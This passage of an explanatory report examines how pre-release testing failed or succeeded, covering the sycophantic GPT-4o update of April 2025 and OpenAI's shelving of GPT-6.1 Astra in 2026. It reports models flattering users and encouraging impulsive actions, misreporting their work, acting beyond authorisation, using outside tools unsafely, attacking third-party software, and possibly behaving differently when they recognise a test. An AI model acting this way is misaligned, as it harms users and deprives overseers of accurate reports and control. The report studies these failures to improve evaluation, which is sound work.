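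One collection describes 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to useful systems. For example, a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis had strong results in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. That model did not generate text, but the case shows how a system can pass its developer's tests and still be of little help to doctors. Without a matching count of successful deployments, the collection can't show how often this happens. Measuring outcomes takes longer than grading replies, so a company would usually have to do it during a staged release.

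### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the evidence behind the release.

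OpenAI's tests before release covered several populations. Offline evaluations used fixed datasets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model informally. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. OpenAI looked at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use.

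The offline results were generally good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

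A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it rewarded in training, and it believes that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test results also included ratings, so a model that had learned to please people could do well in the test because of the fault OpenAI needed to find. More users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but would not have shown whether it was good for them. The A/B test was a form of staged release, and it did not reveal the fault because OpenAI was not measuring it.

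OpenAI withdrew the update because of what it learned from two days of monitoring after the full release, including feedback from users. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not publish a rate of sycophantic replies or an estimate of the harm, so we cannot compare the harm from releasing the update with the harm from delaying it.

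OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality changes as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. Volunteers may notice problems that don't show up in ratings, but the failure rate they experience would not be a reliable estimate for other users, because volunteers may use the model differently.

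### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, after unfavourable tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

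The public accounts come from an interview Jain gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. In the tests, the model did not always report accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how it also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. The tests therefore sampled the model's conduct as an agent, but there are no published failure rates, sample sizes or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how often the behaviour would have occurred in ordinary use.

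The new model did improve on its predecessor in one respect, since it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits against letting it push through obstacles. Averaging task success and obedience into one score might have hidden the decline. OpenAI gave the results on scope and honest reporting more weight than the gain in persistence, which is consistent with a rule whose conditions must each be met separately. The decision came during a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's agents, so it's hard to say whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

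Tests of the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, show that results for this behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI built an evaluation from an incident in which its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute used different simulated tasks and found the opposite ranking. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

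Neither result estimates how the model would behave with ordinary customers. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But the 0% result did not justify concluding that GPT-6 Astra generally stays within its limits, and a release rule based on that test alone would have missed the problem.

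Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the model's decline, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If that training resembles the two evaluations the model did badly on, better scores on them would be weak evidence of a general improvement. New tests of scope and honest reporting would be more informative.

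In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model does professional work better and more efficiently, but gives no figures for how well the model stays within its scope. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. Without that access, some failures during training are less dangerous, even if the models attempt the same actions as often as before.
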